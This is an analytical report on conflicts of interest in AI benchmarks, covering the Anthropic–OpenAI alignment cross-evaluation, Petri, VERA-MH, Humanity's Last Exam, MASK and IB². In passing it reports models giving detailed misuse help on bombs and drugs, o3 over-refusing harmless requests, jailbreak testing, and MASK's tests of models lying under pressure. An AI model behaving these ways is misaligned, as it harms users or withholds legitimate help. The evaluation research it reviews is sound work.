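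The software that connected the models to their tools was a bigger problem, because Anthropic had built and optimised it for Claude. It put tool instructions in the text of the conversation instead of using OpenAI's dedicated system. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool errors in about 6% of transcripts, and Bowman and colleagues were almost certain that this set-up was the cause. They considered the results on sycophancy (excessive agreement with users) and misuse sound, but not those on complex tasks that needed many tools. They also ran Claude without its extended thinking mode.

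OpenAI (2025) likewise wrote that it was "not aiming for exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", because of differences in access and its familiarity with its own models. OpenAI let Claude reason before answering in most tests. One test checks whether a model sticks to its developer's instructions when a user tries to talk it out of them. OpenAI's testers found the attacks for this test by probing OpenAI's own models, then replayed them against Claude. Claude did slightly better than o3. OpenAI said this was to be expected because the attacks targeted weaknesses in its own models. Claude may have other weaknesses that nobody looked for.

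These two tests were probably biased in opposite directions, because software tuned for Claude makes a competitor's model look less capable, and attacks that worked on OpenAI's models make a competitor's model look more robust.

Both companies reported results that were unflattering to themselves:

- Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini to be aligned as well as or better than its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were worse, especially at resisting misuse. They gave detailed help with requests about drugs, bombs and attacks, often after a simple direct request.
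- Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy. On the other hand, o3 refused harmless requests most often, in about 4% of transcripts, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.
- OpenAI found that Claude was the best at following its developer's instructions over a user's, but less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). It noted that errors by its automatic grader explained part of the gap.
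- On OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up.

These findings carry more weight than a company's praise for its own model, because Anthropic had no commercial reason to rank o3 above Claude. The exchange wasn't fully independent, though. Each company relied on the other to relax its filters, and they shared their results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 by then and pointed to the new model's improvements in its opening paragraph, so the worst findings were about models it was already replacing. Anthropic likewise reported progress in its newer Opus 4.1.

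Bowman and colleagues expect such exchanges to remain a small part of their safety work because they take a lot of coordination. They suggest that releasing the tests openly for anyone to run would scale better.

### The transfer of Petri

In 2026 Anthropic went further, giving up control of Petri and handing its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds tools for evaluating AI (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 8 May 2026). Anthropic said the move would help keep Petri independent of any AI lab, so that people across the industry would see its results as "neutral and credible". Anthropic thereby tacitly admitted that its ownership made the results less credible, whatever their quality.

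Anthropic published few terms for the handover of Petri. In its announcement, it compared the handover to its donation of the Model Context Protocol to the Linux Foundation. It didn't say who will pay for Petri's development, whether Anthropic's staff will continue to work on it, or who will settle disputes about what should count as bad behaviour in the test. An outside body that relied on Anthropic for money or engineers would be less independent than its legal status suggests.

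Since the transfer, Meridian Labs has maintained the standard version, so it can add a scenario that Claude handles badly, or redefine misaligned behaviour, without Anthropic's approval. Researchers could already make such changes in their own copies, but other people had no particular reason to adopt those copies.

Meridian Labs, which now develops Petri with a team from the UK's AI Security Institute, has also worked on the problem of unfamiliar software that affected the 2025 exchange. Meridian Labs explains that an add-on called Dish lets testers run a model inside the software that customers use it in. Dish's entry on PyPI, a public index of software packages, lists products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among those it supports, so an OpenAI model no longer has to work in a set-up designed for Claude.

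Petri still has much of Anthropic's design. The non-profit Meridian Labs describes it in the documentation, *Inspect Petri*, as based on work by Anthropic's alignment team. Petri offers more than 170 built-in scenarios and 38 dimensions, close to the 181 scenarios and 36 dimensions Anthropic released. The example commands use one Claude model as the auditor and another as the judge, with an OpenAI model as the target. Users can choose other models, but those who copy the example will have Claude grade a competitor's model, without the mixed panel Anthropic used for its own comparisons.

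Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and after the transfer it still decides which settings to use and which results to publish.

Whether Anthropic also handed over Bloom is less clear. Anthropic announced that it had integrated Bloom with Petri, and Meridian Labs offers a version called Petri Bloom, but the announcement describes a handover only of Petri. The even-handedness test was still in Anthropic's code repository in June 2026. An outside owner would arguably matter most for this test, because people who distrust a company's politics are unlikely to accept its definition of fairness.

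## Spring Health's mental health safety benchmark and its own product score

Spring Health sells therapy, coaching and AI tools to employers and health plans, and says more than 20 million people have access to its services. In October 2025 it released VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health), an open-source test of how safely chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. Its staff later published a validation study in a medical journal, so VERA-MH has a formal declaration of interests, unlike most of the tests described so far. The company has run VERA-MH on its own AI and used the score in its marketing.

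OpenAI's HealthBench left a gap for such a test. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified only 332 conversations about mental health among the benchmark's 5,000. About 15 of those 332 (4.5%) involved suicidal crises.

### How VERA-MH works

One AI model plays a person seeking support and talks to the chatbot under test. A second model, the judge, rates the conversation. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 personas for the simulated users: 30 at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. Other traits, such as age, isolation and openness about suicidal thoughts, vary at random. The paper recommends two conversations per persona, each up to 30 turns long.

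The rubric, written with clinicians, covers five aspects of the chatbot's behaviour:

- whether it notices signs of possible risk
- whether it asks a clear question to confirm the risk
- whether it guides the person to human help
- whether it is supportive
- whether it respects the limits of AI, for example by not diagnosing the user

The judge model rates each aspect as "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" or "not relevant". To choose a rating, it answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, about specific failures. Questions about the worst failures come first, and a "yes" determines the rating for that aspect. Developers can see which failure kept their chatbot from getting the top rating.

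VERA-MH assesses only the text of the chatbot's replies, not pop-ups or alerts that bring in a human clinician outside the conversation. The result is a table of 20 numbers, one for each combination of aspect and rating. Belli and colleagues admit that the table makes chatbots harder to compare, but warn that single scores have known pitfalls.

### What the validation study found

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier version of the benchmark with ten personas. Three AI models each played every persona in one conversation with each of three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro), for a total of 90 conversations. Six clinicians applied the rubric without knowing which chatbot they were rating, and three of them rated each conversation.

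The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed rate of disagreement and D_e is the rate expected if the ratings were shuffled at random. Pairs of clinicians disagreed in 229 of 1,350 comparisons, or 17%. Given how often they used each rating, chance alone would have produced about 72%. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.17/0.72, or about 0.77, which is above the usual threshold of 0.70. But when clinicians did disagree, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale.

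GPT-4o, the main judge model, agreed with the clinicians' majority rating at 0.81, and three other judges scored between 0.77 and 0.82. These averages don't show how often each judge missed a serious risk, which is the error that matters most in a safety test. Of the 106 ratings of "high potential for harm" from the clinicians' majority, GPT-5.2 caught 90 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 82, although Sonnet had the highest overall agreement of the four judges.

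The simulated users were also less varied than planned. Clinicians' ratings of how openly a user disclosed suicidal thoughts matched that user's instructions only 36.5% of the time. People who hide their thoughts are the hardest for a chatbot to help, so a good test needs to include them reliably.

All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and did the ratings as part of their jobs. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians' shared culture and risk-management guidelines may have inflated their agreement. The results show that trained colleagues can apply their employer's rubric consistently (0.77) and that a model can imitate them fairly well (0.81). Clinicians elsewhere might draw the line between safe and harmful replies differently.

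The February 2026 preprint by Bentley and colleagues didn't list the shared employer as a limitation. It also described the simulated users as generally realistic, whereas the journal version calls the evidence mixed. The researchers revised the paper after three outside reviewers examined it, so peer review probably made it more candid.

Bentley and colleagues have published the conversations, the clinicians' ratings and the code, so anyone who doubts the result can ask clinicians from other organisations to rate the same 90 conversations. That would be a modest project and would address the study's main weakness.

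### "Outside the submitted work"

In the journal article, all ten authors declare that they work for and hold equity in Spring Care Inc, apparently Spring Health's corporate name, "outside the submitted work". Medical journals normally use this phrase for ties separate from the research. But according to the funding note, Spring Health supported the study with "employee time and company infrastructure", so the authors' employment was part of how the company paid for the work.

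The phrase may have come from a form. It appears again in the same declaration after a list of one author's patents on depression treatment, where it makes more sense. Nothing in the article suggests that anyone wanted to hide the connection, since the first page lists Spring Health as every author's affiliation.

The wording still matters because it affects how readers weigh the interest. The authors own part of the company that wrote the test, paid for its validation and could benefit if the validation succeeded. Someone who reads only the conflict-of-interest statement would take their shares for something like an investment in an unrelated company. Readers can work out the connection by combining the affiliations, the funding note and the declaration, but a declaration is meant to make it clear on its own.

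The statement also omits that Spring Health sells AI tools of the kind that VERA-MH assesses, and that one of the authors, Adam Chekroud, co-founded the company and is its president. A founder's stake may be far larger than an ordinary employee's. Yet the statement does list smaller ties, including consulting fees and Chekroud's shares in several other health companies.

A clearer disclosure could say, "All authors work for and hold equity in Spring Health, which developed VERA-MH, funded this study and sells mental health AI." A second sentence could describe Chekroud's role.

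The February preprint has no declaration or funding note between its conclusions and references, where the journal version puts them. Belli and colleagues' May 2026 preprint on the newer version gives affiliations but no statement on funding or interests. No rule required either preprint to include one.

### The product's score of 82

Spring Health's AI helps members organise their thoughts before a first session with a therapist. *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI*, an undated post on the company's website by its chief product officer, Mathew, reports that the AI scored 82 out of 100 on VERA-MH. Its first score was 76, which Mathew says was already better than general-purpose chatbots. The test showed that the AI could do more for members in the seconds between detecting a risk and handing over to a clinician. The company improved the AI's guidance at that point, and the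 score rose.

Mathew states that Spring Health co-led development of the test and is scoring its own product. The commercial interest is also clear, because he tells employers and health plans that the result highlights the need for AI tools designed by clinicians, and the page invites them to book a demo. But he doesn't mention that the clinicians in the validation study all worked for the company, or what Spring Health would gain if the test became the industry's standard.

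Readers need more than one document to learn about all the interests, and none of the three states the positioning interest:

| Fact | Journal article's declarations | Belli and colleagues' paper | Product announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors work for Spring Health | Yes | Yes, as affiliations | Yes |
| The authors hold equity in the company | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Spring Health sells AI that the test can score | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
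| Spring Health gains if buyers require the test | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Belli and colleagues discuss the problem of companies using benchmarks for publicity. In VERA-MH's defence, they point out that Spring Health didn't release it together with a product, and that open-source code makes it harder for a single company to game the test. They also warn that a reported score can be gamed or cherry-picked unless an independent body verifies the version and settings. Mathew mentions no such verification and doesn't state the version, the judge model or the number of conversations, so his announcement falls short of what the company's own researchers recommend.

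He also doesn't explain how the table of 20 numbers became a single score. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the formula was

S = 100 × (b + s/2)

where b is the share of ratings at "best practice" and s is the share at "suboptimal". A rise from 76 to 82 could then mean that 6% of ratings went from "high potential for harm" to "best practice", which would be a major safety gain. It could also mean that 12% went from "suboptimal" to "best practice", perhaps because the AI repeated itself less, with no change in the number of harmful replies.

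Chance could explain some of the rise as well. If scores for individual conversations had a standard deviation of 25 points, two runs of 200 conversations each would give the difference a standard error of

√(25²/200 + 25²/200) = 2.5

and a six-point gain would probably be real. With the older set of ten personas and two conversations each, the standard error would be 7.9 points, and the gain could easily be noise. Readers therefore need to know which version the company used.

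Mathew attributes the AI's lead over general chatbots partly to its ability to pass a person at risk to a human clinician. VERA-MH can't measure that handover because it evaluates only the text. The score therefore doesn't show whether the handover works, and it may understate how safe the product is in practice, since a clinician who responds at once is likely to help more than a well-worded message.

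### A safer product or a better fit to the test

Using a test to find a weakness and then fixing it is good engineering. Members who disclose suicidal thoughts may now get better help while they wait for a clinician. But a company can also raise its score by training its AI to give the specific replies that score well on the rubric, such as one direct question about safety followed by a crisis number. The conversations change with every run, but the personas and the rubric are public. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that developers could overfit to the personas.

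The first score, 76, is the fairer one to compare with other chatbots' scores, because Spring Health had not yet used the benchmark results to improve its product. Even that score may be biased in the product's favor if the company built its AI around the same ideas of good practice that it wrote into the rubric.

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate a real gain from a better fit:

- Outsiders could write new personas and run both the old and the new version of the product on them. A real improvement should carry over, while a gain from fitting should shrink.
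- Clinicians from other organisations could compare replies from the two versions without knowing which was which, and without using Spring Health's rubric.
- The company could publish the results for each of the five aspects. If it improved only the guidance before the handover, most of the gain should be there.
- Records from actual use could show whether the AI now misses fewer people at risk, and whether more of them accept help from a clinician.

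The last kind would be the most convincing but also the hardest to collect, because suicidal crises are rare and the records are private. Access is a problem for the others too. Spring Health's AI serves its own members, so outsiders presumably need the company's permission to test it. Almost any research group could check the scores of widely available models, since Belli and colleagues estimate that testing one provider's chatbot costs about $220.

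### Promoting the test as a standard

When Spring Health (2025) first proposed VERA-MH in May 2025, it said the test would "set a new industry standard". In a press release of 11 February, *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (2026), the company urged employers, benefits consultants and policymakers to require VERA-MH when they choose AI tools. Employers are also Spring Health's customers, and a buyer who requires VERA-MH would judge the company's competitors by the company's own test. The release came eight days after Spring Health staff submitted the validation study and more than four months before the journal published it.

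Spring Health (2025) released the test in partnership with a group of experts called the AI in Mental Health Safety and Ethics Council. One member, Nina Vasan, directs a mental health innovation lab at Stanford. The council and a 60-day public comment period brought in outside views, which is more consultation than many company benchmarks get. But Spring Health doesn't say in the release who appoints or pays the council's members, or whether they can overrule the company. It describes the council as a co-developer, whereas Bentley and colleagues thank the council for feedback and help in shaping the test. Every author of each paper is affiliated with Spring Health.

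VERA-MH also has an entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The entry, *VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health)*, carries a disclaimer that the OECD has neither vetted nor endorsed the tools in the catalogue, and it lists no examples of anyone using the test.

The company has also brought VERA-MH into debates on legislation. Wood, a lawyer at Spring Health, wrote *Advancing Safer AI Standards for Children and Mental Health* after the US House of Representatives passed a bill on children's online safety. She called on policymakers to strengthen disclosure requirements so that people can see whether an AI system has been evaluated against clinical safety standards, and offered VERA-MH as "one model". She states that the company co-developed it, but not that the company's own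 AI has a favourable score on it. She does point out that the test covers only adults and that young people need a separate one.

None of this makes the proposals wrong. Chatbots that talk to suicidal people should have to pass demanding tests, and someone has to write those tests. Spring Health (2026) is still expanding its test, and on 25 September it opened a new rubric on harm from others for public comment. If buyers and lawmakers adopt the test, the company's influence over what counts as safe will grow as the test covers more risks.

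### Outside checks and rival tests

No outside group appears to have repeated the validation study or checked the score of 82. Another company, a start-up called The Path, has used the test and claims a score of 95 for its AI, compared with 65 for the best consumer chatbots, according to *New AI Therapy App Claims 95 on Mental Health Safety Benchmark*. If the two companies' scores are comparable, The Path's AI scored higher than Spring Health's product on Spring Health's own test. But The Path's figure is also a vendor's claim, and it doesn't show that the test measures safety correctly.

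Other organisations have written similar tests. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes one by the company mpathic, with 300 role-played conversations about suicide designed by 50 licensed clinicians. OpenAI published its own mental health benchmark in September 2026, and argues in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) that most earlier tests concentrate on emergencies and use broad, predefined criteria. At least the first point applies to VERA-MH, although Belli and colleagues chose a narrow scope to make the test more precise.

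The research lab Transluce published a larger independent evaluation in August 2026, covering more than 50,000 simulated conversations and 77 variants of AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic shared anonymised information about how people use their chatbots for mental health support, which Transluce used to make its simulations more realistic. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to study how the consumer apps differ from the versions that outsiders usually test. Spring Health could allow a similar comparison of its AI before and after an update.

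Grow Therapy, another mental health company with an AI product, has arranged its benchmark differently. Grow Therapy (2026) announced that Stanford researchers will lead the work and that a panel of psychiatrists will help assess the models' replies, so the company will have little say in what counts as harmful. The cases will come from real conversations with Grow's AI coach, with identifying details removed. Grow still influences the test, because its screening system picked out the conversations, and a risk the system missed can't become a test case. Grow also didn't state in the announcement who is paying for the research.

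## Scale AI's leaderboards and Humanity's Last Exam

Scale AI has a different conflict of interest from Spring Health, because it ranks its customers' models on its SEAL leaderboards. It sells training data to AI developers, much of it written or rated by human experts. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) reproduces part of Scale's website that lists OpenAI and Cohere as customers. Scale was evaluating models from both companies at the time.

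Scale sells data to developers whose models it ranks, so it has a commercial reason to avoid ranking those models low. It also benefits when a test shows that every model fails at expert-level questions, because developers then have a reason to buy more expert-written data. But the best models were scoring above 90% on popular older tests, and researchers needed harder ones anyway. Scale's benefit therefore doesn't mean that it made its tests hard in order to sell data.

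Scale's best-known test is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which it made with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit. According to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, HLE was the first leaderboard featured on Scale's website in June 2025, and both OpenAI and Google have included it in reports on their models. Scale therefore also has an interest in its standing in the field, which HLE has improved.

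### What Scale and CAIS disclosed

HLE has 2,500 public questions from mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026), by CAIS, Scale and nearly 1,000 contributors, describes the test. Every question has a short, easily verified answer, so the judge model, OpenAI's o3-mini, only has to decide whether a response matches it. The publisher's preferences have much less influence on this kind of grading than on a comparison of two essays.

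The selection of questions left more room for judgement. Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models, and the organisers rejected any that the models could answer. CAIS and Scale acknowledge that early models scored low partly because of this filter. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human reviewers, who narrowed them down to about 6,000 candidates and then to the final set. CAIS and Scale offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, or $500,000 in total, but the passage on prizes doesn't say who funded them.

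CAIS and Scale list models released after HLE separately in their results table, because the developers of those models could have trained on the questions. They also keep a private holdout set to detect such training. They don't say in the main text of the *Nature* article who at either organisation can see the private questions, which matters because Scale sells training data.

Scale AI's leaderboard page and the *Nature* article on the benchmark disclose little about Scale's interests. The introduction and methodology of the leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, name CAIS as Scale's partner and explain the holdout set and the ranking method, but they don't mention that Scale sells data to some of the developers it ranks. The *Nature* article names Scale AI on its first page as one of the groups behind the work. It declares no competing interests, although OpenAI, whose models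 appear in the results, had been a Scale customer.

Scale and CAIS also published MASK, an honesty test that compares a model's answers under neutral conditions with its answers when it has an incentive to lie. For example, a tester might tell the model to speak for a company that wants to hide a data leak. A model that contradicts its earlier answer fails. This separates lying from ignorance, since a model that gives the same wrong answer both times can still pass. The publishers still choose which kinds of pressure to apply, and they also have a stake in the test's credibility.

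### When the examiner also supplies the training data

Bansal and Maini see advantages in private leaderboards, since secret questions are hard to train on and a company like Scale can afford expert graders. But outsiders have to trust a company that does business with the developers it ranks.

The most obvious risk is that the company designs tests around its customers' strengths, which would put smaller developers that buy nothing from it at a disadvantage. Bansal and Maini also describe two ways a ranking could unintentionally favour customers. The test questions might resemble the training prompts a customer has bought, or the experts who wrote a customer's training data might later grade its model and prefer answers that sound like their own.

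They tested the second possibility in a simulation. GPT-4o played the experts of one imaginary data company and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played those of another. Bansal and Maini chose these two models because they had almost the same rating on Chatbot Arena, so neither company's experts should be much better than the other's. The experiment had four steps:

1. GPT-4o and Claude each answered the same 10,000 instructions.
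2. Bansal and Maini trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another copy on Claude's.
3. Both copies answered 805 new queries.
4. GPT-4o and Claude each judged the two copies' answers to every query and picked the better one.

| Judge | Preferred the GPT-4o-trained copy | Preferred the Claude-trained copy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

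Each row adds up to 803, and Bansal and Maini don't explain what happened to the other two queries.

They calculate a judge's self-bias by taking the number of times it preferred its own copy, subtracting the number of times the other judge preferred that copy, and dividing by the sum of the two. For GPT-4o, this gives

(407 − 314) / (407 + 314) = 93 / 721 ≈ 12.9%

and for Claude

(489 − 396) / (489 + 396) = 93 / 885 ≈ 10.5%

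Each judge made 803 choices between the same two copies, so every vote that one copy loses goes to the other, and the numerator must be 93 in both cases. The two percentages therefore describe the same disagreement, and they differ only because the Claude-trained copy won more votes overall. The arithmetic doesn't support Bansal and Maini's suggestion that the difference may reflect how the two judges evaluate answers or how strongly they favour their own.

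Changing the judge shifted the GPT-4o-trained copy's share of the votes by 11.6 percentage points. Assuming the judges' choices are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 2.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The experiment can't show which judge was biased. If the two copies were equally good, GPT-4o judged them fairly and Claude favoured its own copy. If the Claude-trained copy deserved to win 61% of the time, Claude judged fairly and GPT-4o favoured its own copy. A judge with no connection to either copy could have helped settle this.

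Bansal and Maini also converted the votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess to turn wins and losses into a score. GPT-4o's votes put its copy 7 points ahead, while Claude's put the same copy 81 points behind. Developers have publicly boasted of differences of 5 to 20 points on Chatbot Arena.

### What a simulation with models can show

The real effect is probably smaller than in the simulation, which used language models in place of human experts. Earlier research found that language models recognise and favour their own writing, and people may do this less. A single model also writes in a fairly uniform style, while a data company employs many people with different tastes, and a developer mixes their work with data from other sources.

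But the simulation also left out some sources of bias, because Bansal and Maini deliberately modelled the mildest case, in which both companies act in good faith and customers get no hint of the test's questions or preferred style of answer. If training prompts and test questions also overlapped, the advantage for customers could be larger.

The simulation shows that a ranking could favour a company's customers without any misconduct, but it doesn't measure bias at Scale. Bansal and Maini say they did not see this effect in the SEAL rankings at the time. The simulation is also more relevant to leaderboards where experts choose the response they prefer than to a test like HLE, where the judge compares a short answer with a known solution.

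### The Financial Incentive Statement

Bansal and Maini propose that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" declaring any potential conflicts, but they give the idea only one sentence and provide no template. They compare the statement to the barriers that financial firms must keep between divisions with conflicting interests. The comparison is loose, because a statement would only disclose the risk of Scale's sales staff influencing its leaderboards, which a barrier could prevent. In their conclusion, Bansal and Maini go further and recommend that the organisations involved in training models be separate from those that evaluate them.

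For a useful disclosure on the SEAL leaderboards, Scale would have to name the ranked developers that buy from it, give a rough idea of how much of its revenue they provide, and say whether the same experts write training data and grade models. Some customers might object to being named, as OpenAI's contract with Epoch AI shows, but Scale was already advertising some of its customers on its website.

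Bansal and Maini's own paper has no Financial Incentive Statement. One of Maini's listed affiliations is DatologyAI, a company that curates training data for AI developers. A sentence saying whether DatologyAI competes with Scale would have shown readers how such a statement might work.

### Meta's stake in Scale

In 2025 Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% non-voting stake in Scale, as Weiss (2026) reports in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*. It also hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as its first chief AI officer. This meant Scale was ranking the models of a company that owned almost half of it. Meta's shares carry no votes, but Scale has an obvious reason not to embarrass an investor of that size.

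Meta announced its investment in June 2025, after HLE's release but before its publication in a journal. *Nature* received the article on 7 May 2025, accepted it on 25 November and published it on 28 January 2026. Wang, who is listed as an author, had therefore moved to a company that develops competing models well before the article was accepted. There was time to declare this, but the article declares no competing interests. Keeping track of almost 1,000 contributors is hard, but Wang's move was widely reported.

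Wang was probably not the only one to move to Meta. Summer Yue, another HLE author, is listed last on Meta's 2026 safety report for the first Muse Spark model. Cristina Menghini, a MASK author, is listed first among the report's individual authors.

### Humanity's Last Exam and Muse Spark 1.1

When Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July 2026, critics on social media objected that it was citing HLE, a test made by Scale, which Meta partly owned and Meta's AI chief used to run. Weiss's article on the release doesn't mention the objection, and neither Meta nor Scale appears to have answered it publicly.

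The objection is weaker than it sounds for HLE, because the questions were written before Meta invested in Scale and Scale didn't grade Meta's model. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the company ran the 2,500 public questions itself, following the official method with o3-mini as the judge. When the model could use the web, Meta blocked several sites, including Hugging Face, where people share datasets. Any competitor can run the same test. Artificial Analysis (2026) scores Muse Spark 1.1 at 45% on HLE. This is a useful second source, although Artificial Analysis says it supported Meta with evaluation before the release.

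The critics would have a stronger case if they asked about the questions that Scale and CAIS never published. About 6,000 candidates reached the last stage of review and only 2,500 became public, so up to 3,500 similar questions, including the holdout set, may remain private, and they would make excellent practice material. There is no evidence that any of them reached Meta, but people who worked on HLE now apparently work there, so the question is reasonable. Meta could answer it by stating what its staff can access. CAIS could provide better evidence by running the model on the holdout set and publishing that score next to its score on the public questions.

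HLE was also only one of several tests connected to Scale in Meta's report. Muse Spark 1.1 did well on all of these:

| Test | What it measures | Who ran it on Muse Spark 1.1 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closest rival reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE calibration | Error in the model's stated confidence (lower is better) | Meta | 23.4 | Claude Opus 4.8, 26.5 |
| MASK | Honesty under pressure | Meta | 95.7% | Claude Opus 4.8, 94.4% |
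| FORTRESS | Risk from harmful requests (lower is better) | Scale | 12.3 | GPT-5.5, 16.3 |
| MCP Atlas | Use of software tools over several steps | Scale | 88.1% | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 83.6% |

The first two leads are small enough that the confidence intervals overlap, and Meta describes its MASK result as on par with Claude's. Meta also took its SWE-Bench Pro score from Scale's leaderboard, in the same month that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of that test.

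FORTRESS deserves more scrutiny than HLE. Its questions are private and Scale runs the test, so outsiders can't repeat it. Meta lists the result under "Third-Party Red Teaming" and says in its summary that its evidence includes "independent third-party assessments". But Meta owns 49% of Scale, so the test isn't clearly third-party in the sense used in *FLARE-AI*, even if Scale's staff did the work impartially.

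Meta doesn't mention its stake in Scale in the passages on any of these tests, or when it describes working with Scale on a new test of whether coding agents warn users about risks. Muse Spark 1.1 also came first on that test. Meta is open about its methods, though. For instance, it reports that a bug in an early version of the new test had revealed to the models that they were being tested.

The omission matters because others repeat the scores without their context. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article on the release, names Scale as the publisher of MCP Atlas but doesn't mention that Meta owns part of Scale. It also gives results from JobBench, a test of professional tasks whose creators supplied the Muse Spark score. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 54.7% on JobBench, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 (48.4%) but behind Claude Fable 5 (57.4%), which it had beaten by almost five points on MCP Atlas. The two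 benchmarks cover different tasks, so the change of order isn't evidence that Scale favoured Meta. The results on both do suggest that the model is good at this kind of work, regardless of who runs the test.

### Updating old benchmark pages

Meta writes a new report for every major release, so it could have addressed most of this by adding one sentence: "Meta owns 49% of Scale AI, which created or ran several of the tests below." The company that acquires an interest is usually in the best position to disclose it, because it knows about the deal and chooses which tests to cite.

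It is less clear whether publishers should update old pages. An interest acquired in June can't have influenced questions written the previous autumn, but a new warning might lead readers to think it did. Authors also change jobs often, and nobody could reasonably expect CAIS and Scale to follow the careers of everyone who contributed a question to HLE.

Unlike a finished paper, a leaderboard changes as its publisher adds new models. Each time Scale tests a Meta model, Meta's stake in Scale is a current interest, no matter when Scale wrote the questions. The same applies to anyone who still controls the holdout set, the judge or the decision to correct a faulty question. A short, dated note could cover these cases without suggesting that the original work was compromised. For HLE, it might read, "Since June 2025, Meta has owned 49% of Scale AI. The public questions predate the investment."

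Publishers don't seem to have an established practice of adding such notes when their owners or staff change. Epoch AI comes closest, with its updates on OpenAI's access to FrontierMath and its separate funders page. Scale's preview page for HLE listed 2,700 questions long after the final set had shrunk to 2,500, so readers can't assume that a page still online is current about the test or the company behind it.

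## Iterate.ai's benchmark paper and what a full disclosure statement contains

Readers had to piece together the ties between Scale AI and Meta from several sources. Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, gathered its disclosures in one section of its September 2026 paper on IB². Stenstrom and colleagues also listed their employer's conflict of interest first among the threats to the validity of their results.

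IB² has 128 tasks built on invented business material. The tasks include combining figures from several spreadsheet tabs, reading scanned tables and querying a database of ten million rows. A program checks the answers against 987 fixed criteria, without a judge model. Of the eleven systems tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest (88.34 out of 100) and a combination of two GLM models from Z.AI scored lowest (41.10).

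### What each disclosure lets a reader infer

The authors disclose that they work for Iterate.ai and that competitors sell several of the ranked systems, so readers can infer that low scores for those systems might help Iterate's sales. But they describe the company's business only as selling enterprise AI systems, which leaves out two more specific interests. *Generate Enterprise*, a listing on Amazon's cloud marketplace, describes an Iterate product that searches and analyses documents, spreadsheets and databases, which is much of what IB² tests. *Iterate.ai Documentation* also lists Lifeboat, software for running language models on a customer's own infrastructure.

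Lifeboat matters because the paper's main argument is that buyers should test a model together with the service that hosts it. Buyers who accept this will pay more attention to hosting, and Iterate sells hosting software. The argument may well be right, since the same model scored very differently on different hosts, but readers should know that the company could profit from it. The authors also don't say whether they own shares in their company, although Spring Health's authors did.

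Iterate paid for the study, including $245.99 to run the models. No model vendor, hosting provider or reseller supplied credits, discounts, free use or early access "for this study". This rules out the most obvious favours from ranked companies, but not ordinary business ties. *Iterate.ai and ASA Computers Launch AIcurate*, a company press release published by National Law Review, describes a product built on Iterate's Generate platform that can run models from OpenAI, Meta and others. OpenAI could therefore be both a competitor and a supplier to Iterate.

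The test is also cheap to run, at $245.99 in total, or about $22 per system. Iterate ran each ranked configuration once. Ten runs of each would have shown how much the scores vary by chance and cost about $2,460, so money probably wasn't what kept Iterate from repeating the test.

Iterate also published a record of every full attempt. It launched seventeen runs, published eleven, replaced four with new runs and stopped two redundant ones early. Each of the four replaced runs had scored 5 to 48 points lower than its replacement. A company that wanted to make other vendors look bad would have kept the low scores. Rerunning only some models can still distort a ranking, and GLM, which came last, wasn't rerun. Iterate gives a reason for each replacement and says it made these decisions without consulting the correct answers.

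No ranked vendor saw the test procedure or the results before publication. That meant vendors couldn't press Iterate for kinder wording, but they also couldn't point out mistakes in how Iterate had set up their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had shared their 2025 findings with each other before publication to avoid that kind of misunderstanding.

Iterate had set aside about 30% of the tasks in each of the test's seven groups as a reserve, to detect when a group had become too easy. An employee controlled the reserve, and the company used it up to produce this ranking. By the paper's own criterion, four of the seven groups no longer separate the best systems. This finding goes against the company's interest because it makes IB² less useful as a standard, but nobody can now check it on fresh tasks.

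The benchmark maintainer, the employee responsible for the reserve, is also accountable for ensuring that nobody changes a correct answer after seeing a system's response. A digital fingerprint of the files would reveal such a change, but not an answer that was wrong from the start. Two independent people have yet to review the answers.

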